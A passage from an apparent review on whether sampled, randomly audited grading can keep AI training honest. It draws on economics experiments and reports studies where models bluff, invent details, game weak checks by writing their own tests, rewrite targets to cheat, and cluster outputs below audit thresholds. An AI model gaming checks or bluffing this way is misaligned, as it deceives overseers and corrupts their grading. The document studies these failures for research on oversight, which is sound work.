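Independence, for example, implies the same choice in the first and third questions. Under random payment, 59% of people chose consistently. The figure rose to 69% when Calford and Chakraborty corrected for the distortion by using answers to the third question that were certain to pay. Random payment had therefore made people look less consistent than they were. A separate group of 490 people, who each faced only one paid question, answered much like the people in Part B, which suggests that Part A hadn't spoiled the comparison.

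Presenting decisions separately seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that people will treat each one in isolation. The distortion ranges from nothing detectable in several tests to about 30 points when an experimenter adds a choice designed to cause it.

The random draw can also hide ambiguity aversion, as the hedging argument predicted. Baillon, Halevy and Li tested this in 2022 and estimated that about half of their ambiguity-averse volunteers combined the decisions into one problem, while the other half treated each decision separately. An average over such a group can hide that the payment rule works for some people and fails for others.

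### Paying only some of the participants

Some experimenters save money by paying a random subset of people instead of paying each person for a random subset of their decisions. This is closer to random payment for AI outputs than the usual lottery, because people who aren't selected earn nothing from their decisions.

Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2018), in *Shall we pay all?*, tested the practice with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. They ran four versions, each with 40 people deciding.

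| Sum to divide | Chance that the decision counts | Average gift | Gave nothing | Gave half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | certain | €2.70 | 25% | 28% |
| €10 | one in ten | €2.60 | 25% | 28% |
| €100 | one in ten | €26.60 | 10% | 30% |
| €10 | none | €3.70 | 10% | 48% |

At the same stakes, people who had a one-in-ten chance of being paid behaved almost exactly like people who were certain to be. With groups of this size, the true average gifts could still differ by up to about €1. The last row is the most relevant to honesty. When nothing was at stake, people described themselves as more generous than they were when giving cost them money. A one-in-ten chance of having to pay was enough to eliminate this exaggeration.

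Earlier studies were smaller and less consistent. In 1990, Friedel Bolle paid two of the 20 participants in a bargaining game and couldn't detect a difference between the group's offers and those of 24 people who all got paid. In 1992, Martin Sefton found that people gave more in the dictator game when payment was random, but only 24 pairs played under that condition.

In two experiments on choices between gambles, Freeborn, McAlvanah and Anderson found that participants were less cautious when only some of them were paid than when everyone was paid the same stakes. They were still more cautious than people who were all paid smaller stakes with the same average value. For example, someone with a one-in-ten chance of being paid for a $50 decision would act as if it were worth between $5 and $50. By contrast, Laury found that people didn't discount the stakes to reflect the odds of being paid,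 and in the dictator game those odds made little difference.

In a 2024 study, Ahles and colleagues asked people how much they valued something and compared several odds of having to pay. Drichoutis and colleagues report that people with a 10% or 1% chance of paying gave valuations statistically indistinguishable from those of people who were certain to pay, while people who faced no real payment gave higher ones. Here too, a small chance of consequences was enough to prevent exaggeration.

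In a 2016 review, Charness, Gneezy and Halladay found mixed evidence but concluded that paying for a random subset of decisions or people is at least as effective as paying for everything, and can be better because it avoids wealth effects and hedging. The main risk is that each decision matters less as the number of decisions grows.

### Effort, temptation and true answers

Most of these experiments measured how much risk people take, and none measured lying. Risk-taking is relevant because a bluff can be a gamble, but choosing a gamble isn't dishonest. Experiments on temptation and on questions with a known right answer come closer to measuring lying.

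*Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024) studied the temptation to put off work. Online workers divided a few hundred tedious counting tasks between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday. They chose the split on the Monday, then chose again on the first Wednesday, just before the work began. A worker who is tempted to procrastinate will move tasks to the second week when choosing again. Reddinger used these changes, from the 180 people who finished the study, to estimate how much weight workers gave future work relative to work due the same day.

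When workers knew Wednesday's decision would count, they gave future work only 0.58 times the weight of work due that day. The weight was 0.68 when the decision had an even chance of counting. When each decision had a one-in-ten chance, it was 1.01, which showed no sign of procrastination. Workers were tempted to put off work in all three cases, but they gave in only when the decision was likely to count. An experimenter who used only the one-in-ten version would have concluded that these workers don't procrastinate.

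This result may not mean that sampling makes people behave better when their outputs are graded, because the workers had to do the work a decision assigned only if the draw picked that decision. Someone who writes a careful, honest answer has already made the effort before the sample is drawn. The dictator game has the same limitation, because a generous decision costs nothing unless the draw picks it. These experiments therefore test how people behave when the draw can cancel both a sacrifice and its benefit. They don't test whether people will put in effort upfront for a reward they may not get.

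The largest experiment by Drichoutis and colleagues requires effort whatever the outcome of the draw, and it has a right answer. They gave 2,575 people an imaginary card redeemable for a known amount, either $1 or $3, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The computer then picked a random offer, as in the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak method. The best answer was therefore the card's value, and a wrong answer was a mistake, since people could not profit by lying.

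The chance of being paid ranged from 100% to one in 500, and one group knew they would earn only a fixed fee. The odds made no significant difference. On average, people missed the right price by 51% of the card's value when payment was certain, 50% when the chance was one in 500, and 55% when no payment depended on their answer. Paying for one of the six answers instead of all six made no significant difference either.

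Changing the task did help. In another experiment, 428 people sold similar cards in an auction against three other sellers, where naming the true value was again the best strategy. The average error fell to 17%, but it was no lower with real money than with imaginary money in this experiment either.

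## Whether rare large penalties can replace frequent small ones

Most of the experiments in the previous section varied the chance that a decision would count but kept the payment the same. A developer who grades a smaller share of outputs can also raise the penalty to compensate. By Becker's rule, a fine of 50 on one bluff in 50 deters as much as a fine of 5 on one bluff in five, since both average 1 per bluff, and the rarer fine takes a tenth of the checking. Critics of the rule think frequent checks deter more than rare ones even when the expected penalty is the same.

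### How large a penalty can get

Polinsky and Shavell's survey of the economics of enforcement, *law, public enforcement of* (2008), shows that Becker's argument for rare checks works only until the fine reaches its maximum, which is everything the offender owns. After that, checking less often weakens deterrence.

Suppose someone has $100 and a utility equal to the square root of their wealth. A 50% chance of a $19 fine lowers their expected utility by 0.5, and so does a 5% chance of losing the whole $100. No fine can make a 4% chance deter this person as much, because they have only $100 to lose.

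The same example shows why Polinsky and Shavell objected to extreme fines in 1979. When fines are rare and large, people who still break the law bear a large risk, while the state collects less from them. The average fine here is $9.50 at even odds and $5 at 5%, yet both deter this person equally, and Polinsky and Shavell didn't argue that rare large fines deter cautious people less. When the loss from added risk and lower revenue outweighs the savings on enforcement, a smaller fine with more frequent checks is better.

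A trainer can subtract any number from a reward, so wealth doesn't limit penalties in training as it limits fines on people. But the versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation do limit a penalty's effect. If one answer in a group of eight gets a very large penalty and the other seven get similar rewards, the penalized answer's advantage is about −√7, or −2.65. A penalty of 500 has almost the same effect as a penalty of 50, because the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the penalty. Cutting the audit rate by nine-tenths then cuts the average effect of the penalties by about nine-tenths, and a larger penalty can't restore it. Becker's rule can work in training only if the trainer leaves out that division or applies the penalty after it.

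Mistakes by the grader create a different problem. Let *a* be the chance that the authorities wrongly clear a guilty person they have checked, and *b* the chance that they wrongly punish an innocent one. Polinsky and Shavell's condition for breaking the law is then that the gain exceeds

(1 − *a* − *b*) × *p* × *f*

A grader that misses 20% of bluffs and wrongly flags 10% of honest outputs provides only 70% of the intended deterrence. A larger penalty can make up for this on average, but each false alarm then does more harm. With a penalty of 50, one wrongly flagged honest answer loses as much as ten do with a penalty of 5, and the training update discourages it that much more strongly.

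Very large penalties also leave no room to punish worse offenses more. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, if kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, the threat of punishment gives a kidnapper no reason to spare the victim. Likewise, if any overstatement gets the largest penalty available, a model that slightly exaggerates its confidence loses as much as one that invents a source.

### What deters offenders and volunteers

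Criminologists have mostly sided with Becker's critics. In *Deterrence* (2013), a review for economists, Nagin found that studies of police presence consistently showed a deterrent effect, while studies of lengthening already long prison sentences showed a modest one at most. In a later chapter with the same main title, he concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, drew on his work in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) to tell policymakers that even draconian punishment deters little if criminals think they will probably get away with it.

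The studies behind this conclusion found different effects. In California, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with only one. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and neither did the harsher punishments that young people in Florida face from the age of 18. But in an experiment on unpaid court fines, the threat of a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay. Nagin takes this to mean that severity has diminishing returns, with the first weeks of a sentence deterring far more than the twentieth year.

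A twenty-year sentence may not feel ten times as bad as a two-year one, especially to someone who thinks little about the distant future. This is a reason to doubt Becker's rule that rare large penalties can replace frequent small ones when the penalty is prison, but it doesn't transfer easily to training. A policy gradient doesn't shrink large penalties this way unless the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

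Nagin's other explanation has a closer parallel in training. Someone who is arrested can lose friends, a job and their reputation, whatever sentence they get. Suppose these losses are as bad as a fine of 10. With an even chance of being caught and a fine of 10, the total expected penalty is 10. With a one-in-20 chance and a fine of 100, the expected fine is still 5, but the expected loss from arrest falls from 5 to 0.5, so the total is 5.5. Frequent checks deter more here because the fine is only part of the penalty.

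In a laboratory experiment that held the expected fine fixed, rare large fines tended to deter students better than frequent small ones. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, had 139 students decide in each of 30 rounds whether to pay to follow a regulation or break it and risk a fine. When following the rule cost more than the expected fine, more frequent inspections with proportionally smaller fines reduced compliance in six of ten comparisons. A one-percentage-point rise in the chance of inspection, with the fine reduced to match, lowered compliance by slightly less than one point. In a separate test, 83% of the students were risk-averse, which would explain why the larger fines worked better on them.

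Friesen also describes a 1995 experiment by Block and Gerety in which students responded more to larger fines and prisoners responded more to more frequent detection. Both results fit Becker's theory if the prisoners liked risk, although a survey of hypothetical choices found no difference in the two groups' attitudes to risk. The results with people therefore depend on whom the authorities want to deter and on the consequences of being caught besides the fine, and they don't show that frequency deters more in general.

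### Auditing every road

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment that compared sampled auditing with full auditing in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. In 283 of them, villagers and officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project.

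Engineers estimated how much money had disappeared by digging samples from each finished road to estimate the materials in it, surveying suppliers about prices and asking workers about wages. Olken's team also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and gravel is lost when nobody steals any. On average, the villages had reported spending about 24% more than the engineers could account for. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, to just under 20%, which implies that it was about 28% in villages with the usual chance of an audit.

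The audits clearly helped, but the missing share fell by less than a third even though an audit had become twenty-five times as likely. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedures and would not have proved theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main sanction was that the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Officials also gave more project jobs to relatives, which may have replaced some of the theft. Grading every output would be limited in the same way if the grader can't recognize a bluff or the penalty for being caught is small.

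Olken's experiment tested more frequent audits at a fixed penalty. It therefore doesn't show whether keeping the chance of an audit at 4% and making the penalty twenty-five times as large would have worked as well.

### The same expected fine at three audit rates

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Becker's rule in training, in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model against a proxy reward, a small reward model trained to predict which of two answers is better. The accurate grader was the average of two larger reward models. Both scores used the same scale, so the researchers could subtract one from the other.

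They call the difference rent, after the economists' term for income that someone gains without producing anything of value:

rent = proxy score − accurate score

Some of this rent came from bluffs, because the proxy scored invented details higher than admissions of uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues asked about laws, studies and towns that don't exist, the model made up details 83% of the time before training on the proxy alone and 97% of the time afterward.

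In the audit runs, each output had a probability *p* of an audit. An unaudited output earned its proxy score. An audited output earned

accurate score − *F* × max(0, rent − *τ*)

Here *F* sets the size of the fine, and *τ* is a tolerance, set so that nine in ten of the starting models' outputs had rent below it. All audited outputs lost their rent, a deduction Wang and colleagues call a back tax. Those with rent above *τ* were also fined on the excess.

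They kept *p* × *F* at 1, setting *F* to 50, 20 and 5 for audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. An output that exceeds the tolerance by half a standard deviation is fined 25, 10 or 2.5 if audited, but the average fine is 0.5 in all three cases. Each run lasted 600 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step. Two language models from another company then compared the trained and starting models' answers to 300 prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

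| Audits | Share audited | *F* | Win rate | Share of proxy gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Random, back tax only | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Every output, no fine | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Across the three audit rates with the same expected fine, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues decided that an interval above zero would favor frequent audits and that an interval within 0.03 of zero would favor Becker. With a 2% audit rate, the model did hardly better than with no audits.

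Nearly all of the increase, though, came as the audit rate rose from 2% to 5%. The further gain at 20% was only 0.005, well within the variation between runs. These results are at least as consistent with a minimum workable audit rate somewhere above 2% as with a benefit that keeps growing with frequency.

Full grading did best, raising the win rate by 0.091 compared with no audits. Random audits with a fine achieved 7% of that gain at an audit rate of 2%, 47% at 5% and 53% at 20%. In the fully graded runs, the accurate score also rose more than the proxy score, so the last figure in the table is negative.

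Large fines at a 2% audit rate halved the share of the proxy gain that was rent, from 0.41 to 0.20, about as much as audits at 5% did. The accurate score isn't a neutral measure of these runs, because they trained partly on it, but only one output in 50 received it. By this measure, the fines made the model exploit the proxy much less but didn't improve its answers. For honesty, the drop in rent may matter more than the win rate. Wang and colleagues asked only the models trained without audits about nonexistent things, so nobody knows whether the audited ones invented less.

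### How much of the difference is noise

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to noise in the updates. At an audit rate of 2%, about ten of the 512 outputs in a training step are audited. Early in training, about one output in ten exceeds the tolerance, so only about one output per step is penalized, and that penalty can be very large. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits.

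A fine this large also affects the other answers to the same prompt. The training method compares each answer with the average of the other seven, so the eight advantages add up to zero. If one answer has an advantage of −28.7, the others average +4.1. Some of them may be unaudited bluffs, and the update makes those bluffs more likely. These accidents cancel out over many steps because the auditor is equally likely to catch any bluff, but 600 steps with about one fine each may be too few.

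This kind of trouble is to be expected, because the earlier argument for sampled grading holds only when steps are small and graded outputs numerous. A run at 2% with ten times as many outputs per step would have the same average update as before and about as many audits as a run at 20%. If its win rate rose to match that of the 20% run, noise would explain the gap. Wang and colleagues didn't run that test. The win rates of their three runs at 2% had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with 0.019 for the runs at 5%. Noise would normally make runs differ more, but it can also slow them all down equally, and three runs are too few to measure their spread well.

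The three rates also didn't have quite the same expected penalty. Averaging over audited and unaudited outputs, the expected reward when *p* × *F* is 1 comes to

proxy score − *p* × rent − max(0, rent − *τ*)

The last term, the fine, is the same at every audit rate, but the middle term, the back tax, is ten times as large at 20% as at 2%. The back tax is like the burden of being arrested, which an offender bears however small the fine. For rent above the tolerance, the audit rate makes little difference, because each extra unit costs 1.02 on average at 2% and 1.20 at 20%. Below the tolerance, the back tax is the only penalty, so each extra unit costs 0.02 on average at 2% and 0.20 at 20%.

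Wang and colleagues ran a back tax without a fine to separate the two effects. At an audit rate of 5%, the back tax alone raised the win rate by 0.014, and adding the fine raised it by another 0.029. They conclude that the fine caused most of the improvement, which is reasonable at 5%, but they didn't run the same control at 20%, where the back tax is four times as large. The runs at 100% also had no fine, so they can be combined with the 5% control to estimate roughly what audits of 20% would score without one. The win rate would be about 0.69 if it rises linearly with the audit rate, or about 0.72 if it rises with the logarithm of the rate. The actual runs at 20%, which had a fine, scored 0.714, so the fine may have added about 0.02 there or nothing.

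The back tax alone would not make honesty earn more than invention at low audit rates. On answers from the two starting models, the proxy scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 higher than honest uncertainty, and the rent on the invented details was about 1.5 to 1.6 higher. Under the rule for random audits, honesty earns more on average only when the audit rate exceeds about 30% for one model and 47% for the other. A fine can lower that threshold for inventions whose rent exceeds the tolerance.

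These results come from one small model and one proxy, with three runs at each partial audit rate and two with full grading. Wang and colleagues tested only one expected fine in full-length runs, which they chose after short trials in which expected fines of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 closed 17%, 20% and 44% of the gap in rent between no audits and full grading. A larger fine might deter more at the 2% audit rate, or it might only add noise. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can't count on replacing frequent audits with rare audits and larger fines in a run of ordinary length, but weak evidence that audit frequency would still matter once the noise had averaged out.

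### Choosing which outputs to audit

A developer who can run only a few audits might prefer to audit suspicious outputs. Wang and colleagues tried this with a second proxy, built on a different company's model. They audited an output whenever the first proxy's score exceeded the second's by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that 5% of the starting model's outputs would be audited. As the model changed, the gap exceeded the threshold more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%.

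These targeted audits had a win rate of 0.731, the highest of any partial scheme. That was 0.023 above random audits at 5%, but the interval for the difference (−0.010 to 0.053) includes zero, and the targeted runs made about 60% more audits. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.0026 with targeting and 0.0028 with random audits at 5%, so Wang and colleagues consider the two equally efficient.

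That comparison depends on the audit rate. At 20%, random audits raised the win rate by about 0.0008 per thousand and ended with a lower win rate than targeted audits, despite checking 2.4 times as many outputs. The judges preferred the targeted runs' answers to those from runs without audits, but the accurate grader scored the targeted runs no higher, so the advantage of targeting is less certain than the win rate alone suggests.

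The second proxy was more useful for choosing outputs to audit than for grading them. When Wang and colleagues instead rewarded each output with the lower of the two proxies' scores, the win rate fell to 0.614, below the win rate with no intervention.

A model could also learn to exploit a fixed rule for choosing which outputs to audit. Outputs just below the threshold keep all their rent, while those just above it are always audited, so training could push outputs to cluster just below the threshold. Economists look for the same pattern, which they call bunching, in reported incomes just below the point where a higher tax rate begins.

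Wang and colleagues used the numbers of outputs on either side to estimate how many should fall just below the threshold. They found 3.7% more than expected (interval 0.1% to 7.5%). Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1% (interval −1.1% to 1.3%). The difference was 3.6 percentage points, but its interval included zero (−0.2 to 7.6). Any avoidance was too small to keep the audit rate from rising.

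## What the ungraded outputs earn, and how training on one output moves the rest

A volunteer who makes thirty decisions can change one answer and leave the other twenty-nine alone, which makes isolation possible. Training has no exact counterpart to this, because a language model produces all its outputs from one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a trainer grades one output and updates the weights, the model's answers to other prompts change too, including answers that nobody has graded.

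Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, approximate this side effect with a short formula. Suppose a model judges whether programs contain bugs, and write *x*ⱼ for the log-odds that it calls program *j* buggy. A small training step of size η changes *x*ⱼ by about

η Σᵢ *P*ᵢ ⟨∇*x*ᵢ, ∇*x*ⱼ⟩

The sum runs over the programs *i* in the training batch. *P*ᵢ is how strongly the rewards on program *i* push the model toward "buggy". The product in angle brackets measures how much a weight change that shifts the verdict on program *i* also shifts the verdict on program *j*.

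If that product were zero for every pair, grading a sample would teach the model nothing about the prompts outside it. If it were the same for every pair, all the verdicts would move together. One of the models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained started close to the second case. Training it on one kind of problem moved its verdicts on the other kind 1.03 times as far as training on that other kind directly.

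The earlier result that a properly weighted sample gives the same average update as full grading still holds when outputs share weights, because that average already includes how training on one output changes the others. Shared weights matter most when ungraded outputs keep an uncorrected proxy reward. Training then rewards some bluffs and penalizes others, which changes the same weights in opposing ways, and the stronger effect can make the model more or less honest on prompts of every kind.

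### Gaming can spread, and so can honesty

The programming experiments by Li and colleagues produced both results. Their model could game the weak check by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. The researchers audited a third of the answers that passed, below the one-half threshold set by their rewards.

At the start, the model gamed the check in about a quarter of its answers. After 30 to 40 training steps without audits, it did so in 53%. With random audits of single answers, the figure was 46% to 56% in three runs, and with random audits of whole groups of answers, it was 36% to 52%. Random audits below the threshold did little, as the inequality for random audit predicts.

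After training with random group audits, the model also gamed the check in 49% to 62% of its answers to problems outside the training set, up from 15% at the start. It wrote its own tests even where it had almost nothing to gain. On the easiest third of one set of new problems, which the starting model had solved every time, the share of answers that included the model's own tests rose from 15% to 99%. An audit wouldn't have penalized most of these answers, because their programs were correct.

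Li and colleagues got the opposite result with the same penalty and budget rule when they audited the groups with the fewest passing answers first. Training most strongly reinforces an answer that games the check when few answers in its group pass. In a group of sixteen, its advantage is 3.75 if it is the only answer that passes, but 0.56 if twelve pass. Gaming fell to between 0% and 0.2% of training answers and to 0.3% or less on new problems, with about half as many audits.

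At the start, about half of the answers that gamed the check were in groups where at least twelve of the sixteen passed. The auditor reached those groups last, so penalties in other groups probably caused much of the drop in gaming. This advantage of shared weights has limits. When the audit budget covered only a tenth of the passing answers, gaming ended at 40% and 45% in two runs.

Li and colleagues also tested random audits with the 1/*p* correction, on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by rewriting the target number. At an audit rate of 28%, an answer in which cheating was caught received −5.94 instead of −0.8. The correction brought cheating below 1% in all three runs. Random group audits without it left cheating at 50% in a single run. When they used the correction but also divided by the group's standard deviation, which cancels much of the correction, cheating stayed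 at 19%, also in a single run.

Models trained with the correction solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than models trained with the targeted audits. Grading every passing answer came within about two points of the targeted audits. The correction estimates the update that full grading would give, so the shortfall came from noise and from how the audits were allocated, rather than from that update.

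### Why more verdicts from the cheap verifier don't help

Studying the cheap verifier's verdicts more closely can't guarantee a substitute for expensive audits. Moya and colleagues showed that the training record can't be used to identify wrong accepted answers. They also proved that no method using only that record can guarantee fewer of them without losing right ones.

The proof swaps the labels "right" and "wrong". Suppose the verifier accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, and imagine a second world in which every accepted answer has the opposite label. The verifier accepts the same answers in both worlds, so the training record is the same, and any method based on it makes the same update. An update that makes wrong answers rarer in one world therefore makes right answers rarer in the other.

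Neither more verdicts nor a KL penalty helps, because neither depends on which world is real. But this result is about guarantees, so a method may still happen to work on a particular task, and a person who understands the task may be able to rule out one of the worlds.

Developers also can't count on training to favor a right answer over a wrong one that the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues give a simple example in which a model has a separate adjustable score for each of three answers: a right one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. Whenever the accepted wrong answer is already more common than the right one, training raises its odds relative to the right one, because the model samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often.

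They then simulated a system with 48 possible answers to each of eight prompts, in which the verifier accepted two thirds of the answers at the start. When half of the accepted answers were wrong, correctness fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it rose throughout. Acceptance rose in all three cases.

Changing only the rejected answers could also change the outcome. Even when the starting share of wrong answers was the same, correctness fell early, fell late or kept rising, depending on how the rejected answers resembled the accepted ones. Outputs that receive no reward can therefore still affect how training changes the others.

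### How audit labels correct the update

Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which change in the weights would make wrong accepted answers more common, and then move the weights the other way. If the auditor checks each accepted answer with probability *p*, each wrong answer the auditor finds counts 1/*p* times in the estimate. They apply this correction alongside the ordinary training update.

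Because all outputs depend on the same weights, training that makes wrong answers less likely can also make right ones less likely, for example when both use the same format or begin with the same words. In one of the simulations, the simple correction at first made both kinds of accepted answer rarer.

Their solution removes the part of the correction that would change the total acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if the total stays the same, any probability the correction takes from wrong answers goes to right ones. This assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer.

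They prove that the corrected update makes wrong answers rarer and right answers more common if two conditions hold. The correction must be stronger than the verifier's reward's push toward wrong answers, and the audited answers must include, throughout training, every wrong answer that the verifier accepts and the model has any chance of producing. The second condition is hard to meet for a developer who wants to audit only a sample.

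When audits cover less, the correction still works if the audited errors are similar enough to the others that training against them also reduces the others. In simulations with a fixed set of auditable answers, errors became more common without audits, and the final error rate was lower when the set was larger.

Random audits relax the coverage condition differently, because the auditor might check any accepted error. The estimate from a single batch can still point in the wrong direction.

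### A test with a planted shortcut

Moya and colleagues tried the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 122112 becomes 122121121221. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair but at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint always passed the check but gave a wrong answer.

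Before the test, they trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints, and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 answers per round. The table gives averages over five runs, measured on new prompts.

| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
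| Half of accepted answers audited | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them, and correctness was only two percentage points lower. The model also stopped giving wrong answers in the cases nobody audited.

The task is artificial in ways that favor this result. The researchers taught the model both the right method and the shortcut beforehand, so training only had to change how often it used each. Most of the accepted errors presumably came from copying the hint, so catching a few of them would discourage the rest. If a model bluffed in many unrelated ways, catching a few errors would do less to discourage the others.

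Moya and colleagues rescaled each correction to be at least as large as the ordinary training step, whatever the audit rate, which cancels the weight 1/*p*. Fewer audits made the direction of the correction noisier but didn't make the correction smaller. The test shows that a few audits can be enough to find a good direction on this task, but it provides little evidence about how well the 1/*p* weighting works.

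The step that protects the acceptance rate made less difference than the theory might suggest. The model improved faster with that step, but it reached slightly higher final correctness with the simple correction at all three audit rates.

Li and colleagues had much less success with an adapted version on their arithmetic puzzles. In a single run, cheating rose to 65% with the protective step, while it ended at 15% without it. They adapted the method because the original ruined the model in one step when they trained all its weights, but the original guarantees don't cover the adapted version. The unaudited answers also kept their full reward, so every training step continued to reinforce cheating.

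### A bluff that always pays

In the digit task, a bluff received the same reward as a correct answer. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a harder case for honesty, in which a bluff is certain to be rewarded and an honest answer may not be.

Their model labels a program "correct" or "buggy". With the label "buggy", it must give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a checker can run the program on that input to confirm the failure. No set of tests can similarly prove that a program is correct, so the reward for the label "correct" is always *b*, even if the program has a bug. On a buggy program, the honest label earns *r* if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't.

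The validity rate *v* is the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy program, the bluff earns *b* and an honest attempt earns *vr* on average. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it favors honest attempts when *vr* is greater than *b*.

This comparison leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs as well. With this side effect included, a training step makes the model more honest when

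*ṽr*/*b* > 1 + κ

Here *ṽ* is the validity rate averaged over buggy programs, with the most weight on those where the model is most undecided, because GRPO can't reinforce one verdict over another when all the answers to a program agree. κ is the pull from correct programs relative to the pull from buggy ones, scaled by how far an update on one kind moves the verdict on the other. It would be zero if the model used separate parameters for the two kinds.

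The condition gives only the direction of one small step, and it replaces the effects between individual programs with averages. Both *ṽ* and κ change during training, so a run can start in one direction and end in the other.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simpler comparison in seven combinations of model and task, including programs, logic puzzles, and school mathematics where the guaranteed reward was for saying "I don't know". No run that started with *vr*/*b* above 1 ended with honesty collapsed, meaning 20% or lower.

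### Paying for valid answers and paying at random

Most of their runs used logic puzzles, which ask whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. The reward was 0.6 for claiming, without a valid proof, that the statement follows. That claim is a bluff when the statement doesn't follow. The honest answer in that case is that it doesn't follow, supported by a list of everything that does, which a checker can verify.

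One model's lists were valid 77% of the time before this training. Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for a valid list at 0.737, which made *vr*/*b* about 0.95, slightly in favor of bluffing. They compared this checked reward with a control they call a lottery, which gave the honest verdict a 77% chance of a 0.737 reward whether or not the list was valid. At the start, the two rewards were equal on average.

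In all four runs with the checked reward, honesty fell from about 99% to between 6% and 48%, but recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. In all four lottery runs, it had fallen to 1% or less by the end.

The checked runs recovered because the model got better at the task. Honest attempts earn more reward than bluffs once the validity rate passes 0.6/0.737, about 81%, and under the checked reward it rose to 86% or 87%. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving the honest attempts and losing them to bluffs. Runs could recover from a small disadvantage, but when *vr*/*b* started at 0.80, honesty collapsed in every checked run.

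Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery pays regardless of validity, so improving the list earns nothing. It differs from both the economists' random lottery incentive and random payment for a checked output. Random payment pays a sampled answer only if the accurate grader approves it, so a better answer earns more on average. The lottery's failure shows why pay has to depend on quality, but it isn't evidence against grading a random sample.

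The lottery didn't make models bluff when honest verdicts earned enough reward. At starting ratios of 1.07 and 3, the lottery runs ended 87% and 100% honest. But the lottery didn't improve the evidence for those verdicts. The lists were still valid only 77% of the time, compared with 86% and 87% under the checked reward.

After their honesty collapsed, the models still held information that distinguished true answers from false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training. After the collapse, they tested the same classifier on pairs of puzzles, one where the statement followed and one where it didn't, and it ranked 92% to 99% of the pairs correctly. Because the models kept this information while giving false answers, there is good reason to call the behavior bluffing.

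### The early dip and the ceiling

A ratio slightly above 1 isn't enough to make honesty rise from the first step, because κ is large early in training. On the logic puzzles, in runs that started at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%. It recovered as the model settled on the right answer to the other puzzles, where the statement did follow, and those puzzles stopped pulling the model toward the bluff.

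The dip was much deeper on programs. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that one model called buggy fell from 66% to zero, and had recovered to only 39% after 100 steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, the same model called 92% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps, compared with 26% when it trained on both kinds. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy. Training on correct programs had been pulling the model toward bluffs but also preventing false accusations.

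Giving the honest answer a much larger reward causes the same problem. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements before training that false accusations would start to increase at a ratio of about 2.2. The table compares their two program-checking models after 100 steps.

| Starting ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66% and 65% | 80% and 74% |
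| 2 | 74% and 66% | 79% and 78% |
| 3 | 93% and 87% | 45% and 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models caught more bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who measured honesty only on buggy programs would have thought this reward was better. Each figure comes from one run, so the exact ceiling is uncertain, but both models changed in the predicted direction.

### What sampling would do to these payments

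Bottman and Oblomkov checked every honest attempt, so their experiments don't test sampled grading directly, but their comparison of average rewards can be extended to it. Suppose the reward is 0.60 for calling any program correct and 0.74 for a working counterexample, and 77% of counterexamples work. The table shows the average reward each answer to a buggy program would receive under five schemes.

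| Scheme | Bluff | Honest attempt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every counterexample | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Check one counterexample in ten; the others earn nothing | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
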